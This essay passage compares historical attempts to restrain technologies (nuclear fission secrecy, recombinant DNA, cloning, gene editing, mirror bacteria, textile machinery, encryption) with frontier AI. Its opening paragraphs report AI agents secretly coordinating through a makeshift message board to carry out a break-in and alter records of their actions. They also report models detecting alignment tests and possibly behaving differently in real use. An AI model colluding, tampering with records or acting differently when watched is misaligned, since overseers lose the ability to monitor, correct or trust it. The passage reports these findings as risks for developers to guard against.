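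A company could use AI systems to check each other, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. The attack on Hugging Face shows one way it could fail. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but Chan and colleagues recount that they set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate the break-in and tried to alter the records of what they had done. A developer that relies on agents to report each other has to prevent this kind of cooperation and keep any records it depends on where the agents can't alter them.

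In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. A model that behaves well in an alignment test may therefore behave differently when it does real research.

Faster research would also change how much a lead matters. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead and its progress becomes ten times as fast. If its competitors are still seven months behind, the gap equals almost six years of progress at today's pace, which could give one company or government an overwhelming advantage. If a competitor has automated its research just as well, it can make the original seven months of progress in about three weeks, leaving defenders only that long to prepare.

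Automated researchers could also make it harder to hold back an idea. Clancy's figures suggest that many less important ideas would stay undiscovered for decades if one person dropped them, because few others are looking for them. Millions of AI researchers would have the capacity to look. If an idea has a 2.5% chance of rediscovery each year, there is an 88% chance that nobody will have rediscovered it after five years. If ten times as much searching raised the yearly chance to 25%, the chance of it staying undiscovered for five years would fall to 24%.

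## Past attempts to hold a technology back

When only a few people are looking for an idea, they could in principle agree to keep it to themselves. In early 1939, a laboratory in Paris and another at Columbia University in New York were testing whether a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to persuade both to keep their results secret.

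### Szilard's appeal

Physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron hits it. If each split released two neutrons, and each of those neutrons split another nucleus, the number of splits would double at every step. The 80th doubling alone would use about half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had foreseen such a reaction in 1933 and had warned the British government that it might lead to enormously powerful explosives.

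Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, answered his first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group, that he might later cable a proposal to stop publishing. He sent no cable for almost two months, and in the meantime the French announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but had asked their journal to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friends sent Paris a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would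 exchange copies privately.

The plan came close to working, as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington had promised to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed credit for his discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. Fermi had written to him two days after Szilard's first letter and had not mentioned secrecy.

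On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research. Those programmes would probably have started later if the French had not published, but nobody can say how much later, because physicists everywhere already knew about fission.

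### What the censorship of 1940 achieved

Once the war began, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. When Szilard raised the matter with US officials in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also fission. Turner did not realise that this element, plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb.

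In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of that route. The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks a committee of physicists was blocking every paper it considered sensitive. Authors could keep their claim to a discovery, because Breit expected to publish the papers later with their original dates. According to APS News (2024), *Physical Review* printed many of them in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

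The most famous withheld result was a measurement on graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. In January 1941 German physicists measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

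*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much less likely. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the neutron absorption that Fermi later measured for pure carbon. But German graphite contained boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. By the paper's corrected figures, the best German graphite absorbed almost twice as many neutrons as the graphite the Americans made for their first reactor. A German physicist found the boron within months, but the army concluded that purer graphite was impractical to make, and the steel industry needed the coke it was made from. The Americans succeeded with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and their orders had the highest wartime priority.

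Fermi's figure might still have led the Germans to look harder for clean graphite, but they had lost their supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, before he measured anything. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not good evidence that the wider secrecy worked, since the Germans might have learned of the American project and not believed it.

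### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, wanted his country to resume nuclear research, which it had suspended when Germany invaded. According to The New York Review of Books, he noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics and rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The censorship itself was public knowledge. TIME reported that scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that *The Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

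It is unclear whether Flerov's letter made a difference. By then Soviet spies had obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Soviet physicists had also learned a great deal from papers published before the censorship. In February 1941 one of them used research mostly published abroad to argue that a chain reaction was possible, in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941). Soviet physicists could infer from the silence that the Americans thought a bomb was worth trying to build, but not how to build one. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject gives its competitors a similar clue.

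Stalin authorised new atomic research in September 1942 but gave it few resources. Lavrentii Beria, the head of his secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises the historian David Holloway's research, dates the start of the all-out effort to the weeks after Hiroshima. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a description of the plutonium bomb.

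The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. By one account, the best estimates are that it would have done so by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so perfect secrecy might have gained the United States two or three years. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can calculate how much time the spying saved, because Soviet scientists distrusted the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. He also notes that the security officers who tapped telephones and read mail at Los Alamos caught no spies there.

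A shortage of material slowed the Soviet bomb project more than a lack of knowledge did. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States and its partners had quietly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, knew this and told the Senate in 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. Some physicists guessed five or six years. Groves was right about the obstacles, but he did not allow for a dictator who would overcome them by using prison labour and depriving the rest of the economy of resources.

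The hydrogen bomb is a clearer test of whether rivals need each other's secrets, because the design that Fuchs passed on did not work. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Soviet scientists worked on that design without success until early 1954, then found a workable idea on their own, about three years after the Americans. But news of American work had first prompted their interest.

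### Who controlled the bomb

The physicists had the most influence before governments spent much money. In early 1940 Szilard used his unpublished paper as leverage. Einstein wrote that it would be published unless someone held it up, and a presidential adviser passed this on to Roosevelt. The government's uranium committee then called another meeting. Its chairman at first wanted to leave out Szilard and Fermi because the matter was secret, although they had done the work. In June he dissolved a technical group that included them because he feared trouble with Congress if a project based on the advice of non-citizens failed.

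Szilard was a chief physicist in the wartime project but could not control how others used the bomb. He gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, before the first test, and in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. The petition never reached President Truman. After the war Szilard wanted to write to Stalin about US-Soviet relations, but he could not get legal permission and published an article instead.

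More powerful scientists had little more success. In 1949 a government advisory committee under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled it in January 1950. In the Soviet Union, Peter Kapitsa argued for international cooperation on atomic energy and soon lost his place in the Soviet atomic project. Meanwhile, the secrecy that physicists had begun voluntarily had become a legal requirement. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let a federal commission regulate a broad new category of "restricted data".

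A few physicists could hold back an idea, but they could not build a bomb without uranium, factories and thousands of workers. The governments that paid for these made the decisions. AI researchers who need billions of dollars' worth of chips are in a similar position with their employers.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists kept much more control over recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed a simple way to put such DNA into bacteria, which then copied it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium.

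In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would add genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally have them. The other would add DNA from animal viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers in open laboratories complied.

The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the danger increased. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biology, issued detailed rules based on these ideas. For one class of experiment, the rules required that no more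 than one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. If one in a million escaped, and the two chances were independent, only one in 100 trillion would both escape and preserve the DNA.

Several things helped the scientists set the terms. Berg and his co-signers led the field, so their request carried more weight than Szilard's had. They asked for a short delay to a few experiments, and most researchers could carry on with safer ones. Few people had money at stake in 1974. Once the NIH had written its rules, a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

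In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene broke the rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the result and repeated the work with approved material. Congress considered several bills that year but passed none, so control stayed with the NIH, which took its advice largely from biologists. Tests then suggested that the dangers were smaller than biologists had feared. Bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, for instance, almost never infected mice. In response, the NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979 and soon exempted most experiments.

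The pause succeeded, but it was not a decision to give up the technology. Biologists also judged the risks of their own work, and they left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

### Cloning, gene editing and mirror life

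Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. They needed 277 reconstructed eggs to produce her. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and researchers have refrained from it even in the United States, which never passed a federal ban. As the founders of Mechanize say, a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage. Parents would also gain little, because fertility clinics can offer nearly all of them a safer way to have a child. Scientists who wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells found a substitute when Japanese researchers learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells.

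Gene editing is easier to do than cloning. At a summit in December 2015, scientists from several countries agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for little benefit.

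Several foreign scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans and had not stopped him. The agreement had no inspectors, and the world found out mainly because he wanted recognition. He was condemned instead, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment probably discouraged imitators, but it would not deter someone who kept the work secret.

Biologists are now trying to stop a technology, mirror bacteria, at a much earlier stage. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and they asked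 researchers not to try and funders not to fund the work.

Conditions favored restraint among the scientists who agreed not to make mirror bacteria. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without making a living cell, and a mirror bacterium might kill its maker along with everyone else. But the agreement hasn't really been tested, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and it will be tested if the remaining steps become cheap.

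### Machinery and encryption

Britain tried for decades to keep its lead in textiles. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 and banned the export of cotton machinery from 1774. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America without declaring his trade. He carried no drawings, but by the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island with machines like those Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769.

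The law accounted for only part of the 21-year gap, since American mechanics also had to learn to build and repair the machines. Customs officers could search a ship for a spinning frame, but they could not detect a design that a passenger had memorized. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time British machine makers wanted foreign customers.

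Encryption was even harder for US officials to control in the 1990s, because people could send it by telephone line. Officials classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A computer that could try them all in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

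In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years under US rules that limited the export of encryption, then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's code as a book, which people in Europe scanned into a computer. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing business. The US government lifted most of the limits in 2000.

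Export controls on encryption weakened widely used software for some years, and the harm outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

### Which conditions go with success

The table compares these cases with frontier AI. In the second column, the advantage is what someone could gain by ignoring the restraint.

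| Case | Advantage | Substitutes | Capable actors | Can others see a violation? | Physical bottleneck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Scientific credit, within weeks | Delayed printing | Two laboratories at first | Yes, in print | Slight | Failed |
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Very large, within years | None | One determined rival | Hardly, until a test | Uranium, factories | Delayed |
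| Recombinant DNA | Credit at once, money later | Safer experiments | Few, then many | Usually, in papers | Slight | Held, then relaxed |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment, other stem cells | Many | Only if announced | Donated eggs | Has held |
| Heritable gene editing | Small and slow | Embryo screening | Many | Only if announced | Slight | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror life | Small and distant | Mirror molecules without cells | None yet | Partly, through funding | Years of difficult research | Untested |
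| Textile machinery | Large, within years | Slower hand work | Many | Poorly | Skilled mechanics | Delayed |
| Encryption | Large and immediate | Weaker encryption | Many | Often, but too late | None | Failed |
| Frontier AI | Very large, within months | Specialised tools, for some uses | A handful at the frontier | Data centres yes, ideas no | Chips | No binding limit yet |

Whether restraint held correlates best with how much, and how quickly, someone could gain by breaking it. It gave way where breaking it brought quick military or commercial gains, and has mostly held for cloning and gene editing, where breaking it brings little. Restraint also tends to hold where the technology has substitutes, but partly because substitutes reduce the gain from breaking it.

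The two appeals to scientists fit less neatly. Joliot-Curie in 1939 and the biologists of 1974 had much the same to gain from continuing, yet only the biologists stopped. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. American physicists changed their minds within about a year. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed censorship. By then German troops had overrun France, and Breit needed the agreement of a few American editors rather than of scientists in four countries, though nothing about the physics had made secrecy easier.

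Having few actors helps less than it seems to. Restraint failed in 1939 with only two laboratories involved, while many fertility clinics have the skills to attempt human cloning but no reason to do so. Detecting a development is useful mainly when someone can respond to it. The Americans detected the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 with a monitoring system set up just in time, but by then they could not undo it.

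Physical bottlenecks seem to delay the spread of a technology more than they prevent it. The need for uranium was a better barrier to building nuclear weapons than secrecy was, but it held for only four years against a government willing to commit whatever resources it took.

Of the technologies compared here, frontier AI is most like the atomic bomb. It offers large and quick advantages, few developers can reach the frontier, and they depend on hardware that governments can count. This makes a delay of some years plausible and lasting restraint unlikely. AI is harder to hold back than the bomb because the amount of hardware needed for a given capability keeps falling, as Toner points out, and because companies can sell AI to millions of customers long before it becomes dangerous, which gives them a growing income to protect.

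Restraint could be easier with AI than with the bomb because a developer might lose control of its own AI, a danger that governments did not expect from their own bombs. If developers and governments were as convinced of this danger as biologists are that mirror bacteria would threaten everyone, they would see much less advantage in going ahead. But they would need to be convinced before the profits and military uses became too attractive, and the evidence so far leaves room for doubt.

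Eight historical cases can't establish any of this firmly. Restraint mostly held in three of the seven cases that remain after excluding mirror life, which has no result yet. A feature assigned at random to three of those seven cases would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching exactly the three where restraint mostly held. With five independent features, the chance that at least one would match is about 13%. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. For example, cloning might look like a large advantage today if some country had pursued it.

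The choice of cases is also biased, and the biases may not cancel out. Historians remember dramatic failures such as the atomic bomb, while defenders of restraint cite Asilomar. Technologies that people quietly dropped before building them leave little trace, which would make restraint look rarer than it is. Secret violations are also hard to find, which would make restraint look more successful than it is.
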